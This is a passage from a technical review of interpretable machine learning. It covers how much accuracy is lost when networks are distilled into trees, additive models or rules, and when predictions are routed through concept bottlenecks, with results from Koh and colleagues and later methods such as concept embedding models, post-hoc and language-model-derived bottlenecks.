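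| Suh and Jha's logic networks, average of 20 datasets | 85.5% | 76.9% | 77.9% | 11% | 7.6 |

In the three rows where the gap was more than 10 points, distillation closed at most about a sixth of it. This is probably because the readable form can't represent what the network has learned when the gap is large, and better training targets don't change that. The letter data is hard to classify for both soft trees and logic networks. On the same data, Suh and Jha's teacher scored 97.0% and their best distilled network scored 75.5%.

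### Additive models and rules from language models

A teacher can also help to choose a readable model's structure. A generalized additive model predicts by adding up one curve for each input, and people can plot and read these curves. Some versions also have interaction terms, which depend on two or more inputs together. A few well-chosen interactions can improve accuracy, but each one makes the model harder to read.

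*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) finds the interactions with a tabular foundation model, a large network pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. The researchers apply this model to a dataset, find the combinations of inputs that most affect each prediction, and keep those that turn up most often. The additive model then learns its curves from the ordinary labels. They ranked six models by average error on small regression datasets. The foundation model had an average rank of 1.63, the additive model with four distilled interactions 2.26, and XGBoost, a popular but opaque ensemble of trees, 3.30.

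This is a good result for a readable model, but ranks don't show how much accuracy is lost. A model that always comes second could be losing by a tenth of a point each time, or by ten points. The teacher also accounts for only part of the result, since additive models often do well when trained directly on data. But Jia and colleagues' method chose better interactions than the standard procedure, especially when the model could include only a few.

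*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang et al., 2026) extracts short rules from language models that classify text, for example as spam or toxic. It translates the classifier's internal activity into words and selects the 16 that best separate its two answers. Each rule adds up the positive or negative weights of the active words. On six two-class tasks, the rules gave the same answer as the classifier 88.8% of the time. On average, the classifiers were 92.0% accurate and the rules 86.3%, a loss of 5.7 points. The spam rule lost no accuracy, while the sarcasm rule lost 15 points.

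When a word in these rules was active, it appeared in the text only about a tenth of the time. In the message "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", for example, the classifier's internal activity at "soooo" makes the word "amazing" active. A person can therefore check a rule's arithmetic but can't tell from the message which words should be active.

To run the rules without the original classifier, Gao and colleagues trained a second, smaller network to predict the active words from the text. When they trained it only on the words, the rules agreed with the classifier on 91.1% of inputs. When they also trained it on the classifier's answers, agreement rose to 93.3%, but the network predicted the words less accurately, which made the stated reasons less reliable.

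### When the student disagrees with the teacher

Rudin's objection to added explanations also applies to distilled models, because the student may give different answers from the network or reach the same answers in a different way. As with the two bird classifiers, similar accuracy does not rule this out.

Suppose a network is 90% accurate and its student is 88% accurate. If the student repeats all of the network's mistakes and adds some of its own, the two disagree on 2% of inputs. If they never make a mistake on the same input, they disagree on 10% + 12% = 22%. In general, two models with accuracies a and b disagree on at least |a − b| of inputs and at most (1 − a) + (1 − b), so the difference in accuracy gives only the minimum disagreement.

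One of Craven and Shavlik's tasks was to recognize promoters, stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. TREPAN's tree was 3.0 points less accurate than the network but disagreed with it on 14.3% of examples. There are only two possible answers, so one of the models must be right whenever they disagree. The tree was therefore right and the network wrong on about 5.7% of examples, and the reverse was true on about 8.7%. About one time in seven, anyone using the tree to explain the network would have found reasons for an answer the network didn't give.

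Some of this disagreement arises even when the student doesn't have to be readable. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained student neural networks to copy an ensemble of five networks on CIFAR-100. The best student agreed with its teacher on 86% of test images. Students trained to copy a different ensemble often agreed with the first ensemble almost as much. Much of the agreement therefore probably came from both models being right.

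Stanton and colleagues then gave a student the same architecture as its teacher, which made a perfect copy possible. The student agreed with the teacher on 79% of its training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Agreement reached nearly 100% only when the student's starting weights were already more than a third of the way from random values to the teacher's. The main obstacle to a close copy was therefore the training process. A soft tree also learns by gradient descent, so it may face this problem in addition to the limits of its form.

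A student can also match its teacher's answers without matching its reasons. *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (2026) compared the parts of bird photographs that teachers and students rely on. It found that a student trained only on the teacher's outputs matched the teacher much less closely in this respect than a student trained with the paper's own method.

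Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a network to prevent blackouts in a small simulated power grid by switching connections, then distilled it into a decision tree with 100 leaves. The tree chose the same action as the network in 78.3% of test states. But it would be a misleading account of the network's reasoning, because the network's choices depended mostly on how heavily each line was loaded, while the tree's depended mostly on how the grid was currently connected.

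Yet the tree controlled the grid better, keeping it running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test runs, compared with 37 for the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network had not finished learning and sometimes chose at random between similar actions, while the tree always took the action it rated best.

The usual reply to the objection that a tree copies the network imperfectly is that a tree used in place of the network only has to make good decisions. Stanton and colleagues' experiments support this reply, because some students were more accurate than their teachers, which is possible only if the copy is imperfect.

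The reply is sound, but it means the student needs its own safety tests, because evidence about the teacher may not apply to the student. In one run, the grid tree briefly loaded a line to more than 1.2 times its limit. An average score would not reveal this overload, and comparing the tree with its teacher would not show whether the overload was acceptable.

When the network stays in use, fidelity matters again. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) train additive students purely as explanations in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, and report fidelity and accuracy separately. On records of pneumonia patients, their student and a rival explanation based on SHAP predicted the true outcomes about equally well, with AUCs of 82.2% and 82.3%, but the rival's typical error in reproducing the network's scores was about 30% larger.

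### Whether a large student is still readable

The power-grid tree has 99 tests, and its longest path has 18. An engineer could read all of it in an afternoon. Most of its behavior is easy to follow because one leaf near the top covers 89.6% of the samples and always recommends the same action. An engineer checking the tree for dangerous behavior would also have to read the long paths, which handle the remaining cases.

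Other trees are far too large to read. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) uses trees with about 1,800 leaves at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20, and calls the inputs they test most often an interpretable audit trail. A program can verify such a tree by checking every path, but a person who follows a single decision through 15 or 20 tests still can't know how the tree behaves overall. Liu, Wang and Matwin stop at ten levels because they consider deeper trees extremely hard to understand, and even a ten-level tree can have 1,024 leaves.

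A tree can stay small if it handles only some of the cases. In *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026), a tree copies a language model that supervises another system. The tree acts on a rule only after the language model has confirmed it in more than one episode. People can print and check the rules, but the tree passes every other case back to the language model, which is opaque.

A tree's size matters less if nobody can understand its individual tests. In Frosst and Hinton's digit tree, each filter has 784 weights, one per pixel, and the explanation of a single answer consists of eight filters, or 6,272 weights. A person can view a filter as a picture, and some of the pictures make sense. In a smaller tree, one filter near the bottom separates 3s from 8s by detecting ink in the two places where a 3 would have to close to become an 8. On Connect4, the first filter separates games played at the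 edges of the board from games played in the center. The task is harder for filters near the top of the digit tree, which must separate one mixed group of digits from another. Frosst and Hinton interpreted the filters themselves and did not test whether other people could use them to predict the tree's answers.

The most probable leaf can be on the side of the tree that the first node made less likely. Suppose the first node sends an image left with probability 0.6, and the next node on that side splits evenly, so its two leaves have a probability of 0.3 each. If the next node on the right sends the image to one leaf with probability 1, that leaf has a probability of 0.4 and gives the tree's answer. The filters on the path to that leaf don't show why it was chosen over the leaves on the left.

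The digit results suggest that much of the accuracy comes from the complexity of the tests. Liu, Wang and Matwin's distilled tree, with one pixel per test and ten levels, reached 86.55%. Removing the depth limit raised this only to 88.28%. Frosst and Hinton's tree had eight levels but used every pixel in every test, and it reached 96.76%. The two trees were also trained differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, ten points is a large difference, and the more accurate tree has tests that are harder to read. J-Miner's rules have a similar weakness. They are short only because a network has already turned the text into 16 words.

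Readable student models work best when the reader already understands the inputs. Suh and Jha trace one patient through a logic network that detects hepatitis C from blood tests. The network counted eight points for disease and seven against. The points for disease came from three measurements: alkaline phosphatase above about 41 units per liter, aspartate aminotransferase below about 55, and gamma-glutamyl transferase below about 36. Doctors usually treat a high level of aspartate aminotransferase as a sign of liver damage, so a clinician could immediately question why this model counts a lower level toward disease. No one could similarly question the weight of a single pixel. For photographs, a readable rule needs inputs such as "black wing" or "curved beak", and something has to extract them from the image first.

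## The case that a concept bottleneck costs little

In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network turns the image into readable inputs of this kind. The idea predates the dominance of deep learning. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) scored faces on 65 attributes, such as age and hair color, to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) used 85 attributes to recognize kinds of animal for which they had no training photographs.

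The face classifier made 24% fewer errors than the best earlier method. But end-to-end networks, which predict the answer directly from pixels, soon overtook models of this kind, and many researchers concluded that predicting through concepts reduces accuracy. The early models were not deep networks, however, and in 2020 Koh and colleagues argued that a modern network can include a layer of concepts and remain about as accurate.

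### The two parts of the model

To build a concept bottleneck, Koh and colleagues take an ordinary network, resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and add a penalty that pulls each unit toward its concept. The part of the network up to that layer is the concept encoder, g, and the part after it is the label predictor, f. For an input x, the model's answer is

ŷ = f(g(x))

People have to annotate the concepts in the training data, but not in the new inputs that the model later classifies.

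The bird model's encoder is Inception-v3, an image network pretrained on everyday photographs. It outputs 112 attribute scores, and the label predictor adds them up with a different set of weights for each of the 200 species, or 22,400 weights in all. The x-ray model uses a smaller encoder, ResNet-18, and only ten concepts. Its label predictor is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units, so a user can change a concept and see how the answer changes but can't easily read the rule that connects them. A linear label predictor had similar accuracy.

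Knab and colleagues explain that predicting the label from the concepts alone assumes that the concept set is complete, meaning that it contains everything in the input that helps with the prediction. If two species matched on all 112 attributes, no label predictor could tell them apart, even if the encoder predicted every attribute correctly.

### Three ways to train it

Each training example has an input xᵢ, a label yᵢ and concept labels cᵢⱼ, one for each concept j. Let L_C be the penalty for a wrong concept and L_Y the penalty for a wrong final answer. Both are squared errors for the x-rays, where the model predicts grades, and cross-entropies for the birds.

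Independent training fits the two parts separately:

g minimizes Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)

f minimizes Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)

The label predictor learns from the true concepts, but in use it receives the encoder's predictions, which contain errors that were absent from its training data.

Sequential training fits the same encoder first, then fits the label predictor to the encoder's output:

f minimizes Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ), with g fixed

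The label predictor can now learn to give little weight to an attribute that the encoder often gets wrong.

Joint training fits both parts at once:

f and g minimize Σᵢ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)]

In joint training, errors in the final label update both the encoder and the label predictor. The weight λ sets how much concept errors count in the training loss. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes a standard network trained without concept labels. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

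Suppose a change to the bird encoder would raise the probability of the correct species from 0.6 to 0.7 but also raise the average attribute penalty by 0.05. The species penalty would fall by 0.15. The sum of the 112 attribute penalties would rise by 112 × 0.05 = 5.6, which adds 0.056 to the loss at λ = 0.01 and 0.56 at λ = 0.1. The change would therefore lower the joint training loss at λ = 0.01 but raise it at λ = 0.1.

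Koh and colleagues tried a range of weights for the concept penalties on validation data and kept the one with the highest task accuracy among those that still predicted the concepts well. They chose 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds. The bird loss adds up 112 attribute penalties, so a weight of 0.01 on each gives their average a weight of 1.12, and the attributes as a group count about as much as the species. The x-rays have ten concepts, so 0.01 gives their average a weight of 0.1. When Koh and colleagues tried that setting, the model predicted the concepts less accurately.

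### The x-rays and the birds

The x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. The dataset has 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients. Each data point covers one knee at one visit, and no patient appears in both the training and test data. The task is to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which radiologists use to rate the severity of the disease. The ten concepts are grades for bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and abnormally dense bone in different parts of the knee. Radiologists rely on such features to assign the overall grade, so this concept set should be close to complete.

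The way the data was prepared probably also favored the bottleneck. Radiologists had graded most of the concepts only in patients with an overall grade of at least 2 in one knee at some visit, and the dataset records zeros for everyone else. The concepts therefore couldn't separate most knees of grade 0 from knees of grade 1, so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades, leaving a scale from 0 to 3. This was a sensible response to missing data, but it removed a distinction on which the bottleneck would probably have done worse than a standard network. The standard network might have learned to tell the two grades apart from the image, and the bottleneck could hardly have done so.

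CUB has about 30 training photographs for each of its 200 bird species. One crowdworker, usually not a bird expert, labeled each photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes. These labels are noisy because one person may call a belly red and another reddish brown. Koh's group therefore set the attributes by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows are marked as having black wings, every crow gets the label "black wing". They then dropped attributes present in fewer than ten species, leaving 112.

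Voting removes some labeling mistakes but adds others. A male and a female of the same species get the same labels even if their plumage differs, and a bird gets a leg color even if its legs aren't visible. Saralajew and colleagues found that the species-level labels agree with the original annotations on only about 82% of image-attribute pairs. A model can also get the species-level labels right by recognizing the species first.

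### What the bottleneck cost

The table gives the main results. The x-ray error is the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and true grades on the 0-to-3 scale. The x-ray concept error is the same measure for the ten concepts, in units of each concept's standard deviation. The standard network's concept errors come from linear probes.

| Model | Bird accuracy | Bird attributes wrong | X-ray error | X-ray concept error |
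|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 82.5% | 9.3% (probe) | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) |
| Standard, without the narrow layer | 82.7% | – | 0.443 | – |
| Multitask | 83.8% | – | 0.425 | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 80.1% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 75.7% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Independent bottleneck | 76.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |

On the x-rays, the joint and sequential bottlenecks had about 5% less error than the standard network, a difference several times larger than the variation between training runs. The independent bottleneck's error varied too much between runs to tell whether it did better or worse than the standard network.

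The multitask network was trained on the same concept labels, but its predictions did not have to pass through the concepts. Its x-ray error was 0.425, within run-to-run variation of the bottleneck model's 0.418. Most of the x-ray gain therefore probably came from the concept labels, which a network without a bottleneck can also learn from. The result still supports the claim that the bottleneck itself loses little accuracy, since forcing every prediction through ten concepts did not measurably increase the error.

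On the birds, the joint bottleneck lost 2.4 points of accuracy. The loss comes from tying the units in its narrow layer to named attributes, since the standard network also has a 112-unit layer and lost only 0.2 points by having it. With its units tied this way, the joint model gets only three or four of the 112 attributes wrong on an average photograph. That count overstates how well it predicts attributes, because most attributes are absent from most birds. F1, which ignores correctly predicted absences, is 0.92 for the bottleneck models and 0.77 for the probes, out of a maximum of 1.

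### Where the bottleneck helped

On the x-rays, the sequential model also needed fewer images, matching the standard network with about a quarter of the training data. But each x-ray has ten concept grades in addition to its overall grade, so the sequential model still used about 2.75 times as many labels. Needing fewer images helps when they are harder to get than labels, for example if collecting more requires an invasive procedure and a doctor already looks at each one. There was no such saving on the birds, where the joint model was only slightly ahead of the standard network when data was scarce.

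Koh and colleagues sketch a mathematical reason for gains like the one on the x-rays. Suppose the k concepts are noisy linear functions of d input values, and the label is a noisy linear function of the concepts. Let σ_C² be the variance of the noise in each concept and σ_Y² the variance of the noise in the label. A model's excess error is its error beyond that of the best possible predictor. With enough training data, the excess error of the independent bottleneck, divided by that of the standard model, is at most

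((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

The standard model has to estimate d weights from labels that contain both kinds of noise. In the bottleneck, the label's own noise affects only the k weights that connect concepts to the label. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the bottleneck has at most 10% of the standard model's excess error. If the two variances are swapped, so that the concepts are noisier than the label, the limit rises to 91%.

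When there are fewer concepts than input values, this fraction is always below 1, so the formula never predicts a loss of accuracy. This is because the formula assumes that the input affects the label only through the concepts, which makes the concept set complete. That assumption is reasonable for knees that radiologists grade by these features. It is much less reasonable for bird species, which may differ in ways the attribute list leaves out.

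Concept bottlenecks classified birds more accurately than a standard network when Koh's group changed the backgrounds. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background, using one type for each species in training and a different one in the test. The standard network had learned to use the background, and its test accuracy was 37.3%. The joint and independent bottlenecks reached 51.8% and the sequential one 50.4%. The background was a perfect guide to the species in training, but a poor guide to a concept such as "black wing", because species with black wings appeared against many types of background. Koh's group call this a toy experiment and don't expect every concept set to protect a model in this way. It does show that a bottleneck that is less accurate than a standard network on familiar images can be more accurate on unfamiliar ones.

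### The small loss comes from joint training

The well-known 2.4-point loss of accuracy on ordinary bird photographs is for the joint model only. The independent and sequential models lost 6.5 and 6.8 points.

Independent training may do worse because its label predictor learns from true concepts but later receives predicted ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes sequential training as free of this mismatch. Removing it may have helped on the x-rays, where the sequential model's error was 0.418 and the independent model's was 0.435. It didn't help on the birds, possibly because the encoder has already fitted the training photographs, so the label predictor sees fewer concept mistakes in training than it will on new photographs.

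The joint scheme differs from the sequential one in letting the species loss change the encoder. On the birds, this raised accuracy by 4.4 points, closing about two thirds of the gap to the standard network. On the x-rays, the same scheme did not change the error in the final grade, and it made the concepts slightly less accurate. One would expect this if the x-ray concepts already contain nearly all the information relevant to the label, but the bird attributes predicted by the encoder do not.

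Koh and colleagues say joint training lets the model refine its version of the concepts to improve its predictions. Users may not be able to see this refinement. Suppose two species have black wings, and the encoder gives one a raw score of 3 for "black wing" and the other a score of 6. These scores correspond to probabilities of 95% and 99.8%, so both birds count as black-winged and the concept penalty is small for both. But the label predictor works from the raw scores, so it can use the difference to tell the species apart.

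Koh's group trained another joint model whose label predictor received the probabilities, which are almost the same for scores of 3 and 6. Its accuracy was 77.6%, a loss of 4.9 points, about twice the loss of the usual joint model. They suspect that converting the scores to probabilities makes training harder. Losing the differences between high scores could be another reason, and the experiment can't separate the two.

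Other studies give more direct evidence that joint training changes what the scores contain. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that, in bottlenecks with a single concept, the joint model had a much lower error than a predictor given the concept's true value. The joint model's score must therefore have contained something besides the concept. The independent and sequential models did about as well as that predictor. Saralajew and colleagues added joint training to a bird model that judges each attribute from small patches of the image. A linear classifier's accuracy at recovering the species from the attribute scores rose from 43% to 55%, while attribute accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

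Koh's bird model predicted species more accurately than the stricter models, and its attribute error was also slightly lower. But every bird of a species has the same attribute labels, so a better guess at the species also improves the attribute score. On the x-rays, where each knee has its own concept labels, joint training raised the concept error from 0.527 to 0.543.

The training schemes rank in much the same order in later results on the birds. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.8% accuracy for joint, 64.0% for sequential and 63.9% for independent training, against 91.9% for a black box. These losses of 21 to 28 points are much larger than Koh's, partly because the bottlenecks trained for only 100 passes through the data. After 1,000 passes the joint model reached 79.5%, close to Koh's 80.1%, but its attribute accuracy hardly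 changed, from 95.6% to 95.7%. The gain of almost nine points may come partly from a better-trained label predictor and partly from further changes to the scores of attributes that were already right.

The advantage of joint training varies with the data. On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, Galliamov and colleagues report a loss of 1.7 points for joint training and 4.1 for independent training. On a set of 32 varied categories, the losses were 6.9 and 7.4 points, too close to tell apart. In Koh's test with changed backgrounds, the joint and independent models had the same accuracy, so any advantage joint training had on ordinary photographs apparently did not carry over.

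A published accuracy loss for "a concept bottleneck" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the training scheme. Galliamov and colleagues say that most papers report only the joint version with continuous scores. But Knab and colleagues' table of methods lists about as many works using sequential training as joint training, and far fewer using independent training. Many of the sequential models keep a large pretrained network frozen, so their results don't show how much accuracy sequential training would lose if the whole encoder were trained.

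The choice of training scheme also depends on how the model will be used. Koh and colleagues found that correcting concepts by hand worked best on the independent model, which had learned from true concepts. A birder who mainly wants to correct attributes therefore has a reason to choose that model, even though its accuracy before any correction is 6.5 points lower than the standard network's.

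## The case that better concepts and training can close the gap

The label predictor in Koh's bird model receives only 112 numbers about each photograph, and people chose what those numbers stand for before training began. Many researchers think that such design choices, and not interpretability itself, cause most of the lost accuracy. One number may not be enough to describe a wing, the list may leave out features that matter, and the last layer may use the numbers poorly, but each of these faults has a possible remedy. Bottlenecks built on the same network also lose very different amounts of accuracy, which suggests that predicting through concepts does not in itself cause a fixed loss.

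### More than one number per concept

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replace each concept's single score with a vector, which is a list of numbers. For each photograph and each concept i, the network computes a vector cᵢ⁺ for the case that the concept is present and a vector cᵢ⁻ for the case that it is absent. From the two vectors it estimates the probability pᵢ that the concept is present, then passes on the mixture

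cᵢ = pᵢ·cᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ)·cᵢ⁻

If the two vectors for "black wing" are (2, 1) and (0, −1), and p is 0.9, the label predictor receives (1.8, 0.8). When a birder confirms that the wing is black, p becomes 1 and the label predictor receives (2, 1). The network computes new vectors for each photograph, so another black-winged bird might have (3, 0) instead of (2, 1). The label predictor can then distinguish the two birds even when p is the same for both. The bird model uses 16 numbers per concept, so its label predictor receives 1,792 numbers instead of 112. During training, the method randomly replaces a quarter of the probabilities with the true answers, which prepares the label predictor for human corrections.

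A single number per concept can hold too little information to predict the label. In one artificial task, each example contains two arrows, and the label is whether they point in roughly the same direction. Each of the two concepts records only which side of a fixed line one arrow is on. Two arrows on the same side can still be almost 180 degrees apart, so even correct values for both concepts don't determine the label. Representing each concept with a vector instead of a single number raised accuracy on this task by up to 45 points.

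Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also used CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs. They combined eight yes-or-no attributes into 256 classes but supplied only six of the attributes as concepts, so six correct answers still leave four possible classes. Their model was about 5 points more accurate than a network of the same size trained without concepts. As with the knee x-rays, extra labels may explain the gain, because the concept model was trained on separate labels for six of the attributes that define the classes, while the other network had only the class numbers. The result still shows that a model can output readable concept probabilities without being less accurate than an ordinary network.

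A simpler way to add capacity is a side channel, a path from input to label that bypasses the named concepts. A hybrid model adds unnamed units to the bottleneck, and training lets them carry any information that helps predict the label. Hybrid models of the same size were also about as accurate as ordinary networks. But correcting their concepts had little effect on their label predictions, probably because the label predictor relied on the unnamed units. Corrections had much more effect in the concept embedding model, where each correction replaces a whole vector.

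Photographs of the same species have similar vectors for "has white wings", so these vectors carry information about species as well as wing color. A user sees the concept's probability but not the species information.

### Adding a bottleneck to a finished network

Training a bottleneck in Koh's way requires concept labels for the training images. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this by starting from a finished network and keeping it fixed. For each concept, they collect 50 pairs of images with and without it, which can come from another dataset. A linear classifier that separates the two groups gives a direction vᵢ in the network's feature space. If f(x) is the network's feature vector for image x, the concept's score is

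sᵢ = (f(x) · vᵢ) / ‖vᵢ‖²

A sparse linear classifier, in which most weights are zero, predicts the label from these scores.

On CIFAR-100, a concept bottleneck model with 170 concepts reached 52.0% accuracy, against 70.1% for a linear probe on the same features. Replacing those concepts with 527 phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of facts such as "a cat has whiskers", raised accuracy to 60.0%, which recovered 8 of the 18 points lost. The new concepts needed no example images because the network was CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures to give matching images and texts similar vectors. The vector for the phrase "whiskers" can therefore serve as the concept's direction.

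To recover the rest, they added a side channel. A second linear model r takes the network's original features and adds its scores to those of the concept classifier g:

final scores = g(s) + r(f(x))

Yuksekgonul and colleagues fit the side channel r only after fixing the concept classifier g, so r learns what the concepts have failed to explain. Adding r raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 60.0% to 69.1%, one point below the probe, and switching it off reverses the gain. They found that r changes predictions mostly where g is wrong, but they acknowledge that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. Researchers disagree about whether a model with a side channel still counts as interpretable.

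Using eight concepts from dermatology and no side channel, the concept model nearly matched the original model on one set of skin photographs, where AUC fell from 0.963 to 0.947. On a second set, AUC fell from 0.821 to 0.736. The paper describes both results as matching the original model, which is fair only for the first.

### Concept lists from language models

Like the Label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues, LaBo and VLG-CBM get their concepts from a language model. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a recent version, PS-CBM, which goes from class names to a trained classifier in six steps:

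1. Show a language model four photographs of each class and ask for short visual features, such as "two wings" or "a wet nose".
2. Score every photograph against every phrase with CLIP, and drop phrases that match none of their class's photographs well.
3. Merge phrases whose scores rise and fall together across the photographs.
4. Mark a concept as present in a photograph if the language model listed it for that class and the CLIP score is high enough.
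5. Train a concept layer on a frozen network's features to predict these marks.
6. Train a sparse linear classifier to predict the class from the concept scores.

The older methods differ mainly in how they build their list of concepts and check it against the images. Label-free CBM uses one list for all classes and trains its units to follow CLIP's scores. LaBo writes a separate list for each class. In Zhao's tests it averaged 7,900 concepts, compared with 545 for PS-CBM. VLG-CBM uses an object detector to look for each concept in the photographs.

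Zhao and colleagues tested all four methods and a linear probe on 11 datasets, with the same CLIP encoder. Average accuracy was 76.3% for the probe, 72.2% for Label-free CBM, 75.1% for LaBo, 75.8% for VLG-CBM and 78.4% for PS-CBM. LaBo and VLG-CBM were close to the probe, and PS-CBM, the newest method, was more accurate than it.

PS-CBM's lead over the probe probably doesn't come from the concepts alone. The CLIP scores in steps 2 and 4 came from a version of CLIP that was more accurate than the encoder, so PS-CBM learned partly from a better network, as in distillation, while the probe learned only from the class labels. When Zhao and colleagues switched to an encoder stronger than the network that supplied the scores, the lead shrank to 0.6 points. Label-free CBM still lost 3.9 points and LaBo 1.2, about as much as before.

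### Concepts taken from the network itself

A language model given only the class names may propose concepts that the images don't show. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports suggestions such as "warm to the touch" for skin lesions. Its method, M-CBM, starts instead from what the unconstrained network has already learned to detect.

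It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a feature vector a as a longer list h in which most entries are zero, then reconstructs a from h. Training minimizes

‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where â is the reconstruction and the second term penalizes the total size of the entries. Ideally, each entry of h then responds to one recognizable thing. A language model that accepts images, GPT-4.1, looks at ten photographs that activate an entry strongly and ten that don't, and proposes a name.

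The name is only a guess at what the entry detects, so De Santis and colleagues have GPT-4.1 label the named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 photographs. They then train a new concept layer on these labels instead of using the entry itself as the concept. Naming and labeling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts used on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories.

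They also limit how many concepts a decision can depend on. For each class, they multiply every concept's score by its weight and count how many of the largest products make up 95% of the total, ignoring signs. If the products are 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5, the count is three. With an average count of five, M-CBM was 73.7% accurate on the birds, compared with 76.7% for the original network and 58.1% for Label-free CBM under the same limit. M-CBM lost 4.0 points on ImageNet and 6.6 on skin lesions.

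The losses, averaged over six limits from five to 30 concepts, were 2.5 points on both the birds and ImageNet and 3.9 on skin lesions. Label-free CBM's loss on the birds fell from 18.6 to 5.6 points, so some of the gap reflects how short people want the explanations to be. De Santis told Engineers Ireland that uninterpretable models still outperform M-CBM.

*Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses a related method that extracts concepts from a trained network, rebuilds each image's feature vector from a few of them, and trains a linear classifier on the rebuilt vector.

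AnyBottle, the method of Stammer and colleagues, also begins with a sparse autoencoder but keeps only the entries that a task needs. A small black-box classifier on the same features acts as the teacher. In each round, the method fits the teacher's outputs as well as it can with the concepts chosen so far and calculates what is left over, the residual R. It then looks at the images with the largest residuals, finds the regions that matter to the teacher but not to the bottleneck, and collects concepts that are active there. Each candidate j gets the score

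‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖

where cⱼ lists the concept's activation on every image. The score is high for a concept that is active where the bottleneck and the teacher differ in a consistent way. On a ten-class task, the eleventh round added a concept for toothed chains, which improved the recognition of chainsaws.

Across six image datasets, AnyBottle used an average of 145 concepts and was 0.4 points less accurate than its teacher. With randomly chosen concepts, it needed 231 and lost 2.1 points, so choosing concepts well improved accuracy and shortened the list. However, four of the six datasets have only 10 to 20 classes, and a short list may not work as well for a thousand classes.

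AnyBottle can also stop early, adding concepts in a fixed order only until its confidence is high enough. It used two concepts for one photograph of a gorilla and 14 for a difficult one of a polar bear. It names the concepts only after choosing them, and Stammer and colleagues have not yet verified the names.

### Training the bottleneck to imitate a probe

Better concepts don't help if the last layer uses them badly. Tapli and colleagues therefore use distillation, with a linear probe on the same encoder as the teacher. Their method, CBM-Suite, first trains a small network to reproduce the concept scores of a vision-language model, which is a model like CLIP that compares images with text. It then trains the final weights W to minimize

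α·[H(y, q) + λ‖W‖₁ + (1 − λ)‖W‖²] + β·T²·KL(p, q′)

H(y, q) is the usual penalty for a wrong label, and the two terms after it keep W sparse and small. KL(p, q′) measures how far the bottleneck's probabilities q′ are from the probe's probabilities p, both computed at temperature T. The printed formula takes logarithms of raw scores, which can be negative, so the version here uses probabilities.

On ImageNet100, which has 100 categories, the plain bottleneck lost 9.0 points of accuracy. Distillation reduced that to 5.8, closing about a third of the gap. On Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene, distillation raised accuracy from 33.64% to 35.44%, closing about an eighth of the gap to the probe's 47.33%. Some of this gain may come from the sparsity penalty having less relative weight once the training loss includes another term.

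Distillation changes only the weights that combine the concept scores, not the scores themselves, so it could not have closed the whole gap if the scores lacked the necessary information. Changing the source of the scores had a larger effect. The figures above use scores from a vision-language model called SAIL. With the same encoder but scores from another model, SigLIP, the bottleneck reached 90.12%, 1.2 points below the probe.

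A stronger encoder reduced the loss further. With Perception Encoder, the best of the four that Tapli and colleagues tried, the probe reached 96.56% and the bottleneck 96.14%. ImageNet has 50 test photographs per category, so this 0.42-point gap is 21 photographs out of 5,000, which could be due to chance. The same encoder lost 3.0 points with SAIL's scores, so the encoder alone does not explain the result.

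Tapli and colleagues caution that their distilled bottlenecks still need tests for leakage. They chose a nonlinear concept layer because linear layers scored above 85% on ImageNet100 even with meaningless words as concepts.

### Keeping the original predictions

*Concept Bottleneck Model with Zero Performance Loss* (Wang, Popel and Sulam, 2025) avoids the loss in accuracy by leaving a trained network's predictions unchanged. Its method, CBM-zero, maps the network's features to concept scores invertibly, so the original features can be recovered exactly from the scores.

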